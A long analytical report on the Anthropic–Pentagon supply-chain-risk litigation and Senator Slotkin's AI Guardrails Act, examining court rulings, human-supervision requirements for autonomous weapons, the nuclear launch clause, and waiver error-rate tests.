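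The Fifth Amendment's due process clause generally entitles a company to notice and a chance to respond before the government both damages its reputation and takes away a legal right, here the right to compete for federal work. Anthropic knew that the Pentagon disliked its terms, but it learned the factual basis for the designation only through the lawsuit. Lin thought an earlier exchange could have cleared up Michael's misunderstanding about access to deployed models. She saw no emergency that justified skipping it, since the Pentagon decides when a new model goes into use. Hegseth's plan to keep using Claude for up to six months is also hard to reconcile with a claim of urgency.

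Anthropic lost one argument, that Trump's order violated the separation of powers. It won the right to compete for federal contracts and do business with defense contractors, but the ruling does not oblige the Pentagon to accept the company's limits on surveillance or autonomous warfare. Lin wrote that the Pentagon "is undisputedly free to select the AI vendor of its choice". Her March injunction had also left the department free to stop using Claude and switch to another supplier by lawful means.

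### The D.C. Circuit's ruling

*Anthropic Challenges the Pentagon's Supply Chain Risk Determination* (Hickey, 2026) explains that a company excluded by an agency under § 4713 has 60 days to petition the Court of Appeals for the D.C. Circuit. No trial court hears the case first. Anthropic asked the appeals court to suspend the designation in the meantime, and a three-judge panel refused on April 8. MeriTalk reported that the judges weighed "a relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against the prospect of judges managing how the Pentagon obtains AI during a war. Acting Attorney General Todd Blanche called the decision "a resounding victory for military readiness", according to Fox News' *US military confirms use of 'advanced AI tools' in Iran conflict*.

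The April order left the merits undecided. The law firm Jones Walker noted that the panel described the questions as "novel and difficult" and asked both sides to explain whether Anthropic could affect its models before or after delivery. Lin had found for the company on that same factual issue in March.

The judges were already divided at oral argument on May 19. Karen LeCraft Henderson said she saw no evidence of malice and called the designation "a spectacular overreach by the department", according to Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026). Gregory Katsas was less interested in whether the current version of Claude was safe, because within months the Pentagon would need a newer version that might behave very differently. He and Neomi Rao suggested that AI's unpredictability and the government's distrust of the vendor could together be enough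 to justify the designation, according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* (2026).

On September 25 the court upheld the designation 2–1, in an opinion written by Katsas and joined by Rao. Law professor Eugene Volokh published long extracts from the opinion in *Anthropic's First Amendment Claim Against Department of War Rejected* (Reason, 2026). Nobody claimed that Anthropic had sabotaged anything or stolen data, so the case depended on whether it might "otherwise manipulate" its product. The majority gave "manipulate" a broad dictionary meaning, roughly to operate or control something, whatever the motive. On that reading, a company can manipulate its own model by training it to refuse certain tasks, even openly and with good intentions.

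The majority found "ample support" for the Pentagon's view of the risk. Anthropic admitted that it "encodes restrictions into Claude", and these had more than once stopped the model from doing what government users asked. The judges also cited a recent dispute over whether the contract barred using Claude in an overseas military operation, which had left the Pentagon unsure whether the model would perform when needed.

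Lin had considered the refusals at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention and the question about the overseas operation weak evidence of a risk. The majority also did not distinguish Anthropic's contractual limits from the refusals that Claude learned in training, although accepting "all lawful uses" would have removed only the contractual limits.

On the First Amendment, the majority accepted that Anthropic's advocacy was protected and that the exclusion harmed the company, but found that the advocacy had not caused the exclusion. Reason's *Anthropic’s “Supply Chain Risk” Designation Stemmed from Its Refusing to Agree* (2026) reproduces this part of the opinion. Anthropic had argued for limits on AI since its founding, yet the Pentagon awarded it a contract in July 2025. The department kept negotiating after Amodei published his essay in January, and acted only after he refused the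 contract term. The judges treated Hegseth's insults as incidental to a business complaint and concluded that "the nub of this dispute was contractual".

They also rejected the due process claim, because the Pentagon had promptly told Anthropic about the exclusion and the reasons for it, then given the company a fair opportunity to contest them.

Henderson based her dissent on the meaning of the statute and did not reach the constitutional claims. She read "manipulate" in light of the words around it, such as "sabotage" and "maliciously", and agreed with Anthropic that it refers to intentionally subversive acts carried out by deception. She observed that under the majority's definition, a person manipulates a doorknob by turning it. She concluded that Anthropic did not meet the definition of a supply chain risk. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's case history, *Anthropic PBC v. United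 States Department of War*, mistakenly reports that she argued it did.

Frazier (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, also criticizes the majority for relying on a dictionary when Congress's own words pointed to a different kind of threat. The dissent seems to have the better reading. If any control over a product counts as manipulation, then every software company would be manipulating what it sells, and the word "maliciously" earlier in the same list would add almost nothing. But the majority's position has some basis. In 2018 Congress had the older defense law as a model, and it wrote "any person" where that law had "an adversary" and "manipulate" where it had "subvert". Those changes could well mean that Congress wanted the new law to be broader.

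### How both rulings can stand

The two courts reviewed different actions. Lin ruled on Trump's order, the contractor ban and the § 3252 designation, and had no authority over the § 4713 designation. The D.C. Circuit ruled only on the § 4713 designation, and its decisions do not bind a federal court in California. A judge could also consistently accept both readings of "supply chain risk", because a company that openly restricts its product might "manipulate" it without being an "adversary" who would "subvert" it.

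Together, the rulings leave Anthropic shut out of the Pentagon but not the rest of the government. Civilian agencies can use Claude, and defense contractors can use it for work unrelated to the military. The Pentagon can keep Claude out of its own systems and out of what contractors supply for those systems.

The constitutional findings are harder to reconcile. Lin saw punishment for speech, while the D.C. Circuit saw a failed negotiation in the same few weeks. Part of the difference comes from the burden of proof, since Lin required the government to show that it would have acted regardless of the speech. The courts were also reviewing different measures. A frustrated customer might drop a supplier from military systems for business reasons, but those reasons would not explain forbidding thousands of private companies to trade with it. Hegseth may therefore have had a contractual reason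 for one action and a retaliatory reason for the other, though he announced them in the same post. The courts disagreed more directly on due process. Lin thought Anthropic was entitled to a hearing before the designation, while the D.C. Circuit accepted one afterward.

Neither case is necessarily over. On October 13 Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear its case, and the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse still listed it as ongoing in mid-November. *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* (Morse, 2026) predicted on November 20 that the full court would probably agree to the rehearing, because it had reversed rulings that favored the executive branch in three major cases since 2018. Three cases are a small sample, but the prediction is plausible because the panel was split and judges have rarely interpreted the statute.

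In California, the government appealed Lin's March injunction to the Ninth Circuit on April 2 without seeking an emergency stay. That court paused the appeal at both sides' request until the D.C. Circuit ruled. Any appeal from the August decision would also go to the Ninth Circuit. If the Ninth Circuit agreed with Lin's view of the motive while the D.C. Circuit kept its own, the Supreme Court would have more reason to step in.

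### What a vendor risks by holding out

Both courts accept that an AI company may ask for limits on how the military uses its model, and that the Pentagon may refuse them and buy from someone else. The D.C. Circuit majority wrote that the First Amendment did not require the department to continue a relationship it considered a security risk, and Lin never suggested that the department had to keep buying Claude. It remains unsettled how much a company can lose beyond the contract if it insists on those limits.

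If Lin's approach prevails, a vendor that refuses the Pentagon's terms might lose its sales to the department, but officials could not label it an adversary for refusing or order other companies to avoid it. Under the D.C. Circuit's approach, the vendor could lose all its work on Pentagon systems, including subcontracts, and officials could formally find that its product endangers national security.

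The second approach matters more for the next vendor. Challenges to § 4713 go only to the D.C. Circuit, so the Pentagon can avoid Lin's reading by relying on that statute instead of § 3252. Other agencies have the same power over their own purchases. The majority's reasoning is also hard to limit to Anthropic, because every leading AI company trains its models to refuse some requests. A vendor that moved its limits from the contract into the model would fit the majority's idea of manipulation even more closely. The Computer & Communications Industry Association, a trade group, similarly warns in *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) that the ruling widens the definition and leaves contractors less certain of their position.

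The Pentagon is unlikely to exclude every supplier whose model sometimes refuses requests, since it would have nobody left to buy from. The more realistic danger is that officials will raise the possibility of a designation only when a vendor resists their terms, as Hegseth did on February 24. Even an unsuccessful designation can be expensive for the vendor. Anthropic told the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California that the full set of measures could cut its 2026 revenue by "multiple billions of dollars". More than a hundred business customers contacted it with concerns, and one partner switched to a competing model for its work with the Food and Drug Administration. Anthropic could afford to fight in two courts at once, but a smaller company might reasonably decide that no usage policy was worth the risk.

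Neither court appears to have recommended that Congress set rules for military AI. Lin discussed Congress mainly as the author of § 3252, whose limits she enforced. The D.C. Circuit majority acknowledged "profoundly difficult questions" about the military's use of AI, including the dangers that a model might invent targets or shut down in combat. It left the president and the Secretary of War to balance those risks, which assumes that Congress has not done so itself. A statute could do so for the Pentagon's own conduct, as the AI Guardrails Act would, but that bill has no provision protecting vendors from designation.

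## How Slotkin introduced the AI Guardrails Act and tied it to the dispute

Slotkin called for legal limits on military AI before the Pentagon and Anthropic broke with each other. She is a former CIA analyst and Pentagon policy official who sits on the Senate Armed Services Committee. On February 26, the day Amodei rejected the Pentagon's final offer, the committee questioned two nominees for Pentagon posts. Slotkin spent much of her time asking Mark Ditlevson, the nominee for homeland defense, about the dispute.

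In the Senate Armed Services Committee's *To Consider the Nominations of* (2026), the transcript of the hearing, Slotkin describes "an AI company" with two conditions but never names Anthropic. The company's AI was not to help develop weapons that kill without a person in the kill chain (the steps from finding a target to striking it) or conduct mass surveillance of Americans. She said Hegseth had refused both conditions. She told Ditlevson that the Pentagon had "really no law, that's not your fault, that's on us", and asked her colleagues to address the issue in the defense authorization act.

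She also asked why Hegseth would not promise never to use AI for mass surveillance of Americans. Ditlevson answered that, to his knowledge, the office he hoped to lead ran no such program. When she asked him to confirm that the law forbids the department from targeting Americans for their views, he deferred to the Pentagon's lawyers. Pentagon officials publicly said something close to the promise she had asked about that same day, but they would not write it into the contract.

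Slotkin gave a reporter the same explanation that day. "This is happening because Congress has not put clear limits" on AI in lethal weapons, she said in Axios' *Congress rips Pentagon over "sophomoric" Anthropic fight* (2026). She also thought the two sides should take more time if they needed it.

| Date (2026) | The dispute and the war | Congress |
|---|---|---|
| February 26 | Amodei rejects the Pentagon's offer | Slotkin asks her committee to legislate |
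| February 27 | Trump and Hegseth cut Anthropic off | |
| February 28 | American strikes on Iran begin | |
| March 4 | Anthropic receives the formal designations | |
| March 9 | Anthropic sues | |
| March 11 | | Axios reports that Senate Democrats are drafting limits |
| March 17 | | Slotkin introduces S. 4113 |

Slotkin introduced the bill 18 days after the talks collapsed. Axios' March 11 report, *Dems drafting AI guardrails for autonomous weapons, domestic spying*, covers legislation that Senator Adam Schiff, a California Democrat, was drafting, and does not mention Slotkin. Her remarks at the hearing are better evidence of where her bill came from. They show that, at least a day before the talks collapsed, the dispute had already led her to want a statute on both of the issues Anthropic had raised.

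### What Slotkin said, and what reporters said for her

Slotkin's office did not repeat the connection to the dispute when it presented the bill. Neither its press release, *Slotkin Legislation Puts Common-sense Guardrails on DOD AI Use Around Lethal Force* (2026), nor the accompanying one-page summary, *AI Guardrails Act*, mentions Anthropic or a contract. The closest reference is a link in the press release to video of a recent hearing at which Slotkin pressed nominees about AI, probably the exchange with Ditlevson.

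In the press release, Slotkin instead repeated her criticism that Congress is "behind in putting left and right limits on the use of AI". She often uses the phrase "left and right limits", which comes from the firing range, where the limits mark the sector a soldier may shoot into. It suits a bill that permits most military AI and restricts a few uses.

Reporters connected the bill to the dispute. The Hill's *Slotkin introduces bill limiting Pentagon AI use* (2026) called it the latest Democratic pushback against the Pentagon's treatment of Anthropic and said it "appears to touch on the assurances Anthropic pressed the Pentagon for". MeriTalk said only that the bill followed the dispute. Both articles quoted Slotkin and her office only from documents released with the bill, so the reporters probably inferred the connection from the timing and subject. Axios stated the connection more firmly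 in June, when *Dems introduce bill for "responsible" defense AI* (2026) listed Slotkin's bill among those "to come out of the Pentagon-Anthropic spat".

Slotkin named Anthropic herself that month in an interview with ChinaTalk, a podcast and newsletter on technology and China. She said "the whole debate with Anthropic brought up" the point that the rules for AI in the kill chain should not be up to "any one Secretary of Defense or any one company". She wanted the rules in legislation so that nobody could make them "too onerous or too lax", so "we took a stab" at writing some, she said. She was directly saying that the dispute led to the bill. Although she said this three months later, after her committee had taken up the limits, it agrees with what she had said in February.

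Slotkin objected to a company writing the rules just as she objected to Hegseth writing them, so she was not endorsing Anthropic. Her position was closer to Emil Michael's than her party's general reaction would suggest. Michael had complained in February that a single vendor should not add its own policies to what Congress has passed, and Slotkin wanted Congress to pass rules of its own. Her colleague Mark Kelly, an Arizona Democrat, was more willing to defend Anthropic. He said in March that it was reasonable to expect any contractor to have views about what the military should and shouldn't do, according to Axios.

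She also described existing law differently from Anthropic. Amodei argued that the surveillance limit was needed because the law had not caught up with AI. Slotkin's office presented its surveillance clause as reinforcing protections Americans already have, and listed three constitutional amendments, the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act and the National Security Act of 1947. This argument is easier to make to senators who dislike new restrictions, but it plays down the problem that worried Amodei.

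### China, faster adoption and the war in Iran

The U.S. Senate's *AI Guardrails Act of 2026* (2026), as Slotkin introduced it, begins by calling for more military AI. Its first subsection is a "sense of Congress", a statement of opinion with no legal force. It says the country "must aggressively adopt artificial intelligence" in its armed forces to keep its military lead, while making sure the Pentagon's use of it is secure and reliable. The language comes from the Trump administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025. The one-page summary also urges the Pentagon to field AI "at speed and at scale".

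Slotkin gave China as the main reason for this. In the press release she said the United States must win the AI race against China, and at the February hearing she had spoken of a classified race between the two countries. Michael cited the same rivalry to argue against written limits, saying China might not accept any.

The pro-adoption language was good tactics, since Republicans could hardly object to a sentence taken from the president's plan, but Slotkin probably also meant it. While discussing Pentagon purchasing, not her bill, she told ChinaTalk that the American military takes years longer than China's to adopt new technology and that the Pentagon needs more flexibility.

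The war in Iran is harder to count as a motive. The first American strikes came on February 28, and Axios reported on March 11 that the military had used Anthropic's tools in the war and might still be using them. The war must have made the subject more pressing for senators who had thought of AI targeting as a future problem. But Slotkin had asked for legislation two days before the strikes began, and her office didn't mention Iran in the press release or the summary. When she criticized the war, she objected to its cost in the Office of Senator Elissa Slotkin's *Slotkin statement on voting no in the Armed Services Committee* (2026) and told ChinaTalk that Congress had never authorized it.

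The summary also argues on principle that militaries must decide which decisions stay with people "regardless of the merits of AI-enabled decision-making", because some decisions are too consequential for machines. Anthropic instead argued that current models were not reliable enough for weapons, and left open the possibility that later ones might be.

The bill follows the principle only partly. The Secretary of Defense could waive its restriction on lethal autonomous weapons for a system shown to err no more often than trained people do, so permission can still depend on how well the system performs. Only the nuclear clause bars machines from making a decision regardless of how good they become.

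### The nuclear clause

The clause bans the Defense Department from using AI "for the execution of launching or detonating a nuclear weapon". Neither of Anthropic's two limits corresponds to this ban. The closest the negotiations came to nuclear war was the disputed exchange about whether Claude would help defend against a missile attack. Slotkin did not raise nuclear weapons with Ditlevson either.

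The ban has no exceptions and no expiry date, and the bill's waiver does not extend to it. Its reach is short, though. A nuclear launch comes at the end of a chain of steps:

1. Satellites and radars detect what may be an attack.
2. Officers judge whether the warning is real.
3. Advisers brief the president on the options, which planners have matched to targets in advance.
4. The president decides and confirms his identity.
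5. The order goes out, and crews verify it and launch.

"Execution" most naturally means the fifth step. The Pentagon could still use AI to interpret the warning, choose the targets, rank the options and recommend one to a president with perhaps ten minutes to decide. Past false alarms have occurred in those earlier steps. In November 1979, a training scenario running on a computer at the North American air defense command looked like a real Soviet attack until officers checked it against the sensors. People controlled the weapons throughout, and the danger was that they would believe the false warning. The clause would not address an AI system that made a similar mistake more convincingly.

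The military is interested in these uses. General Anthony Cotton, then head of the command that runs American nuclear forces, said in October 2024 that AI would improve the command's decision-making but must never make the decisions.

Slotkin's office described the clause as leaving the decision to launch "solely with the Commander-in-Chief, not machines", but the text mentions neither the president nor the decision. In one respect the clause is stricter than that description, because it has no exception for AI that people supervise. A crew might break the law by using an AI tool to check the authenticity of a launch order the president had already given.

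How often that problem would arise depends on what counts as AI. The bill uses a broad definition from a 2020 law, which covers machine-based systems that make predictions, recommendations or decisions toward goals people have set. Some software already in the launch system might meet that definition. A crude automatic trigger, such as a device that fires when it loses contact with headquarters, might not, even though it would remove people from the decision far more completely.

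The office also said the bill's safeguards would apply "across the full AI lifecycle", starting with development and testing. But the nuclear weapons clause restricts only use, so the Pentagon could build and test an AI launch system as long as it never used the system to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon.

### Where the clause came from

Slotkin's nuclear clause has a longer and more bipartisan history than the Anthropic dispute. It goes back at least to a 2023 bill by three Democrats, Senator Ed Markey and Representatives Ted Lieu and Don Beyer, and one Republican, Representative Ken Buck. That bill, which Congress did not enact, would have denied federal money for any nuclear launch by an autonomous system without "meaningful human control". According to TechYes, it also covered systems that "select or engage targets" for a launch, which Slotkin's clause leaves out.

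Its sponsors wanted to make an existing policy permanent. TechYes notes that in 2022 the Pentagon's rules already required a person to take part in every step essential to "informing and executing" a president's decision to begin or end the use of nuclear weapons. "Informing" covers warning and advice, so Slotkin's clause is narrower than the policy was, though it would bind presidents who might drop the policy.

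In November 2024, President Biden and President Xi Jinping of China agreed that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. In December, Congress included a statement of policy in the defense act for 2025 that AI should not compromise nuclear safeguards, including the principle that carrying out a president's order requires deliberate human action. The statement is law, but it does not forbid any particular use of AI.

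The executive branch's own rule has proved less durable. A framework that accompanied Biden's 2024 memorandum on AI in national security barred agencies from removing humans from those same nuclear decisions. Trump rescinded the memorandum and its associated guidance in June 2026, presumably including the framework. The administration may well keep humans in those decisions, and no official appears to have proposed removing them. Still, the rescission, which came less than three months after Slotkin introduced her bill, is a good argument for putting the rule in a statute.

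It is a weaker argument for her particular wording. Senator Kirsten Gillibrand, a New York Democrat on the same committee, introduced a bill on June 2 that would forbid the Pentagon to use AI to "target or launch" nuclear weapons, according to her office's *Gillibrand Introduces Groundbreaking New Bill* (2026). Adding targeting to Slotkin's ban would close one of its larger gaps, though not the one around early warning. Slotkin may have preferred a narrow ban because almost nobody opposes it. It would also require the Pentagon to change little or nothing, at least if "execution" has its ordinary meaning.

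### Reception

Slotkin introduced the bill alone. The American Institute of Physics (AIP) lists no cosponsors in its tracker entry, *AI Guardrails Act of 2026* (2026), and MeriTalk found no companion bill in the House when it reported the introduction.

Democrats had shown sympathy for the bill's aim. On February 27 Chris Coons of Delaware, the senior Democrat on the Senate subcommittee that funds the Pentagon, described Anthropic's two limits as "commonsense policies" (Office of Senator Chris Coons, *Ranking Member Coons statement on Pentagon–Anthropic dispute*, 2026). Gary Peters of Michigan complained that the administration was trying to break a contract it had signed. But several Democrats preferred to write their own bills. The Office of Senator Adam Schiff (2026) announced in March that he would introduce one after consulting industry and experts, and Gillibrand and a group of House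 Democrats followed in June. These other bills probably explain the lack of cosponsors for Slotkin's bill better than any dislike of its text does.

Republicans said more about the dispute than about the bill. Before the break, Thom Tillis of North Carolina called the public quarrel "sophomoric" and said Congress needed to weigh in if a tool could lead to mass surveillance. Roger Wicker of Mississippi, who chairs the Armed Services Committee, expected the two sides to settle and noted that the Pentagon had other suppliers. Neither senator committed to supporting legislation, though Tillis came close.

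Protecting the vendor was a more partisan issue. In early March, Representative Sam Liccardo, a California Democrat, proposed an amendment to bar agencies from retaliating against technology companies that limit how customers use risky products. It failed on a party-line vote. Slotkin's bill does not address such retaliation. Whether or not she intended this, Republicans could support her limits without taking Anthropic's side.

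The Pentagon's best-known reply to limits of this kind was a response to Anthropic, 19 days before Slotkin introduced the bill. On February 26, Parnell said the Pentagon had no interest in the two disputed uses, and Michael said both were already barred. Neither statement covered nuclear launch. If the Pentagon does already comply, the bill would change little for it. Officials had rejected that reasoning when Anthropic offered it, but part of their objection was to a private company setting the terms, which does not apply to Congress.

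Support for limits on military AI widened in the spring. In April, a coalition of faith leaders asked Congress to require meaningful human control over AI-enabled weapons, according to Axios' *Bipartisan lawmakers push human oversight of AI weapons* (2026). In late May, Vice President JD Vance told graduates of the Air Force Academy to be "jealous and selfish" about their role as decision makers in war. NOTUS's *Lawmakers Move to Draw Red Lines Around the Pentagon's Use of AI* covered the speech in early June and also reported that Slotkin expected her limits to go into the committee's starting draft of the 2027 defense act. She took this as proof that the parties agreed, since nothing controversial would have made it into that draft.

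## The bill's clause on lethal force compared with Anthropic's limit

The Senate bill limits autonomous weapons in two sentences in subsection (b)(3). The first bars the Pentagon from using AI to apply lethal force through autonomous weapons without "appropriate levels of human judgment and supervision". The second requires every other use of AI in such weapons to be consistent with the January 25, 2023 version of Directive 3000.09. Under subsection (c), the Secretary of Defense can waive these rules for a particular system.

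### Judgment and authorization

Senator Elissa Slotkin's office described the ban in stronger terms. According to its press release, the bill would stop the Pentagon from "firing autonomous weapons to kill without human authorization", and people would authorize "when and how" the weapons fire. The clause does not use the word "authorization" or otherwise require a person to approve a strike.

Authorization is a person's act at a particular time, and an investigator can later check whether it happened. Judgment can come long before a strike. A commander might conclude that only enemy forces are in a valley and send a drone to hunt tanks there for an hour. That may well be an appropriate level of judgment. But nobody authorizes when the drone fires or which tank it hits, so the mission fits the press release only if the launch order counts as authorization for every strike.

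The ban still goes further than the directive in two ways. The directive requires weapons to be designed so that commanders and operators can exercise judgment. It also requires the services to train operators to do so, but nothing in it makes a strike unlawful if nobody exercised enough judgment. The bill applies to the "employment" of force, so the Pentagon could break the law even with a well-designed weapon. If an operator had a working override but had walked away from the screen, the weapon would still meet the directive's design standard, but the strike might violate the bill.

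The bill also adds the word "supervision", which the directive's standard lacks. The directive's glossary does define a related term, an "operator-supervised" weapon, as one that lets an operator step in and end an engagement "before unacceptable levels of damage occur". If the bill's "supervision" means the same thing, the Pentagon would need a waiver to use a lethal drone that keeps choosing targets after losing contact with its operator. The directive allows such a drone after senior review. The waiver requirement would be a serious new restriction, because enemies jam radio links and a main reason to build autonomous weapons is that they can work without those links.

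The phrase "appropriate levels of" probably applies to supervision as well as judgment, so Pentagon lawyers could argue that a low level of supervision is appropriate for some weapons, such as an officer tracking where a drone is and when it should return. They would have more trouble arguing that the appropriate level is zero, because courts try to give every word of a statute some effect. The bill therefore seems to require somebody to follow what the weapon is doing, but it doesn't settle whether that person must be able to stop it.

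### An undefined term and a dated directive

The bill defines only one term, "artificial intelligence". Slotkin left "autonomous weapon system" undefined, perhaps because she considered the directive's definition settled. A court would probably consult that definition, since the clause cites the directive by name, although the directive's glossary limits its definitions to the purposes of the directive.

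The *HALO Act* (2026), a U.S. Senate bill that Senator Adam Schiff's office published, covers a weapon that can "identify, select, or engage" targets without further human involvement. The directive's definition of an autonomous weapon requires it to both select and engage targets. A weapon that found targets on its own and then waited for a person to fire could therefore count as autonomous under the bill, but would not under the directive.

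The phrase "all other uses" in the clause's second sentence is also ambiguous. The more sensible reading is that it covers everything the ban doesn't forbid, including lethal force with adequate judgment and supervision. The 2023 directive, with its two senior reviews, would then become a legal requirement for all autonomous weapons that use AI. But the phrase could also mean only uses that don't involve lethal force, in which case the bill would legally require the directive's reviews for a drone that fires rubber bullets but not for one that fires missiles.

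The date matters because the Pentagon is under orders to revise the directive. A statute that cites a document by date normally adopts the text as it stood on that date, so a later revision would not change the law. If the Pentagon dropped the review that takes place before formal development, the bill would still require it for weapons with AI. If the new directive were stricter, officials would have to follow both versions. Even a harmless reform, such as replacing one of the reviewing officials, might leave the department with two procedures until Congress amended the law.

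A new definition would be harder to deal with. If the revised directive no longer treated operator-supervised weapons as autonomous, the 2023 definition would still govern the duty to follow the 2023 directive, but the Pentagon could claim that the new definition applied to the ban on lethal force. That argument is weak because the sentences setting out the duty and the ban both use the term "autonomous weapon system", but somebody would have to challenge it. Slotkin could have ruled it out by copying the 2023 definition into the bill.

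The bill would also not freeze the directive's requirements as fully as it appears to, because the 2023 text requires AI in weapons to be consistent with the Pentagon's Responsible AI Strategy and Implementation Pathway, a separate document that officials could rewrite. The department's five ethical principles for AI would be harder to change because the directive prints them in full. One principle calls for the ability to "disengage or deactivate" systems that behave in unintended ways, which supports a stronger reading of "supervision".

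The bill would also write the directive's exceptions into law. The deputy secretary could still waive senior review for "urgent military need", because a weapon fielded that way is consistent with the 2023 text. Like the directive, the bill applies only to the Defense Department, so it doesn't cover the CIA, which has played an active role in armed drone operations abroad. Harvard Law School's Human Rights Clinic criticized the directive for that omission.

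### How the waiver works

The bill's waiver is harder to obtain than the directive's own, but it can set aside much more.

| | Directive 3000.09 | AI Guardrails Act |
|---|---|---|
| Who can grant it | deputy secretary of defense | Secretary of Defense, "without delegation" |
| What it sets aside | the senior review | the ban on lethal force without adequate judgment and supervision, and probably the duty to follow the 2023 directive |
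| Conditions | "urgent military need" | "extraordinary circumstances", and errors no more likely than with trained operators |
| Time limit | none | one year, renewable for up to a year |
| Notice to Congress | within 30 days, under the 2026 defense act | within 5 days |

The Secretary begins by certifying in writing to the congressional defense committees that extraordinary circumstances affecting national security require the waiver. The bill doesn't define these circumstances, and judges rarely second-guess such a finding. The Secretary also certifies that the system is no more likely to produce "a result inconsistent with commander intent" than trained people doing an equivalent job in equivalent conditions.

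The waiver then takes effect without a vote. It applies to one system, so the Secretary cannot exempt all armed drones at once, but a single waiver could cover thousands of copies of the same drone for a year. The bill does not limit the number of renewals, but each one requires the same certification, so the Secretary would have to find each year that the circumstances were still extraordinary.

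Congress must be notified within five days after the Secretary issues a waiver, whether for formal development or for fielding. Another notice is due within five days if the military substantially changes the system's algorithms, missions, surroundings or targets, or if it expects different enemy countermeasures. Slotkin took this list from the directive but weakened its effect. The directive requires a new senior review for such a change, while the bill's waiver requires a new notice. The bill doesn't clearly require the Secretary to certify the changed system again.

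Each notice must give the reason for the waiver, describe the weapon and state how long the waiver should last. The 2026 defense act already requires the same information when the Pentagon waives the directive. Slotkin's bill adds:

- assessments of how well and how reliably the system performs in realistic conditions
- the training, doctrine and tactics for using it
- the area and period of intended use
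- measures to make failures and unintended engagements less likely and less harmful
- clear procedures for operators to switch its functions on and off
- a way to monitor the system continuously after deployment
- results of realistic tests comparing its errors with those of trained operators

The notice must be unclassified, though the Secretary can put details in a classified annex. Members of Congress might therefore learn the test results without being able to discuss them in public.

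Most of the list comes from the directive's requirements for fielding a weapon, but the comparison with human operators is new. Under the directive, officials must reduce unintended engagements to "acceptable levels" while still achieving the mission, and they decide what is acceptable.

For formal development, the directive requires test plans, because there is usually no finished weapon to test at that stage. The bill would require test results for a waiver, including from operational testing. Taken literally, this would make a development waiver almost impossible to justify honestly. Slotkin may have wanted that, but it looks more like a side effect of using one list of requirements for both stages.

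### The error-rate test

Suppose, with invented numbers, that trained operators make a mistake in 2% of realistic trials, and that the Pentagon tests a drone on the same task. If the drone's true error rate were also 2%, its chance of completing *n* independent trials without a mistake would be 0.98 to the power *n*, which first falls below 5% at 149 trials. The Pentagon would therefore need at least 149 trials without a mistake to show with 95% confidence that the drone errs less often than the operators. If the drone made one mistake, the Pentagon would need at least 236 trials in total.

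The bill doesn't set 95% or any other confidence level, so an official could run 20 trials, see no mistakes and report an error rate of zero. But a drone that errs 5% of the time, two and a half times as often as the operators, would have about a 36% chance of completing 20 trials without a mistake. If the bill required more confidence, the military would often have to run a longer test to prove that even a drone that errs only 1% of the time was better, because that drone would have just a 22% chance of completing 149 trials without a mistake.

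The operators' rate is also uncertain. If the 2% came from four mistakes in 200 trials, their true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.5% to 5%. The bill calls for a "documented" rate, so the Pentagon would first have to measure how often people fail at the same job. It probably has good records for some tasks and none for others.

Even a sound test would compare error rates and ignore the total number of mistakes. If operators carry out 100 engagements a month and err in 2% of them, they make two mistakes. A system with the same error rate that carries out 1,000 engagements a month makes 20. It would pass the bill's test but, if the mistakes are of the same kind, harm ten times as many unintended targets. Autonomy makes a larger number of engagements more likely, since part of its appeal is that one operator can oversee many weapons.

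However, drones and people may make different kinds of mistakes. If a commander wants to destroy tanks, missing a tank and hitting an ambulance both go against the commander's intent. A drone that rarely misses tanks but hits more ambulances than people do could therefore have the lower overall error rate. The bill doesn't require the Secretary to give more weight to hitting an ambulance, though a careful reader on a committee might notice the difference, because the notice to Congress must also cover misidentified targets and unintended actions.

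Copies of the same software also tend to fail together. One human operator might mistake a decoy for a tank when another would not, but a thousand drones running the same model could all make that mistake at once, and an enemy who discovered the flaw could exploit it. The directive already requires tests against an adversary who adapts, which should catch some of these failures, but not those that depend on tricks the testers haven't thought of.

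The comparison may be least useful when people can barely do the job. Against a swarm that arrives faster than an operator can react, trained people might fail in 90% of trials, and a system that failed in 80% would pass. It might still be right to use that system to defend a base, since people would fail more often. The low standard is more worrying for an offensive weapon, because the military can usually delay or call off an attack.

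The bill leaves the choice of testers to the Pentagon. The directive gives the department's director of operational test and evaluation a role in setting standards and evaluating results, but the Secretary doesn't need that official's agreement to certify a system. Requiring that agreement would have made the certification much more credible.

### Three cases under both texts

The first case is a drone that picks its own targets inside an area a commander has approved. It is an autonomous weapon under the 2023 definition, so it would need senior review. If an operator watches the video feed and can call off an attack, the Pentagon would have a good argument that the drone meets the bill's requirements for judgment and supervision. Anthropic's limit, as Amodei defined it, probably also allowed Claude to help run this drone, though the contract wording described by the U.S. District Court for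 the Northern District of California makes that less certain.

If the drone loses its link and keeps attacking on its own, Anthropic's limit most likely rules out using Claude to select the targets, because the commander approved the area but nobody oversees the selection. Under the bill, the drone is unlawful without a waiver if supervision requires being able to intervene, and may be lawful if it requires less.

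The second case is missile defense, which led to one of the angriest exchanges in the negotiations. *Understand Anthropic vs. Department of War* (CDR Salamander, 2026) includes a transcript of a podcast interview in which Emil Michael describes two scenarios he put to the company. In one, AI picks out the real drones in a swarm and aims a laser at them to protect a base where a thousand soldiers are sleeping. By Michael's own account, Anthropic thought it could work on that. In the other, the military has two minutes to stop a Chinese hypersonic missile, and he says the company told him to call.

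Anthropic has denied giving that answer. According to Semafor, Amodei repeated at his February 24 meeting with Hegseth that the Pentagon could use Claude to automate missile defense. If the company's account of its drafts is right, its limit would have allowed both uses.

The bill would probably allow them too, though it has no exemption for missile defense. Destroying an unmanned drone kills nobody, so it may not count as "lethal force", another term the bill doesn't define. Then only the 2023 directive would apply, and it exempts operator-supervised systems that defend bases from senior review when their targets are equipment. If the laser counts as lethal force, the bill would probably still allow it as long as an operator can shut it off.

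The hypersonic missile case is less clear. A shield over an American city might fall outside the directive's exemption for defending bases, crewed ships and vehicles, and deployed drones, so it could need senior review. But that review would take place before the military built and fielded the system, and nothing in the bill would require an officer to ask permission during the two minutes.

In the third case, a language model ranks targets and a person approves each one. Neither the bill's clause nor Anthropic's limit restricts this. The clause covers only autonomous weapons, and under the 2023 definition a weapon is semi-autonomous as long as an operator keeps control over the choice of targets. Anthropic objected to removing people from the decision, and in this case a person still makes it.

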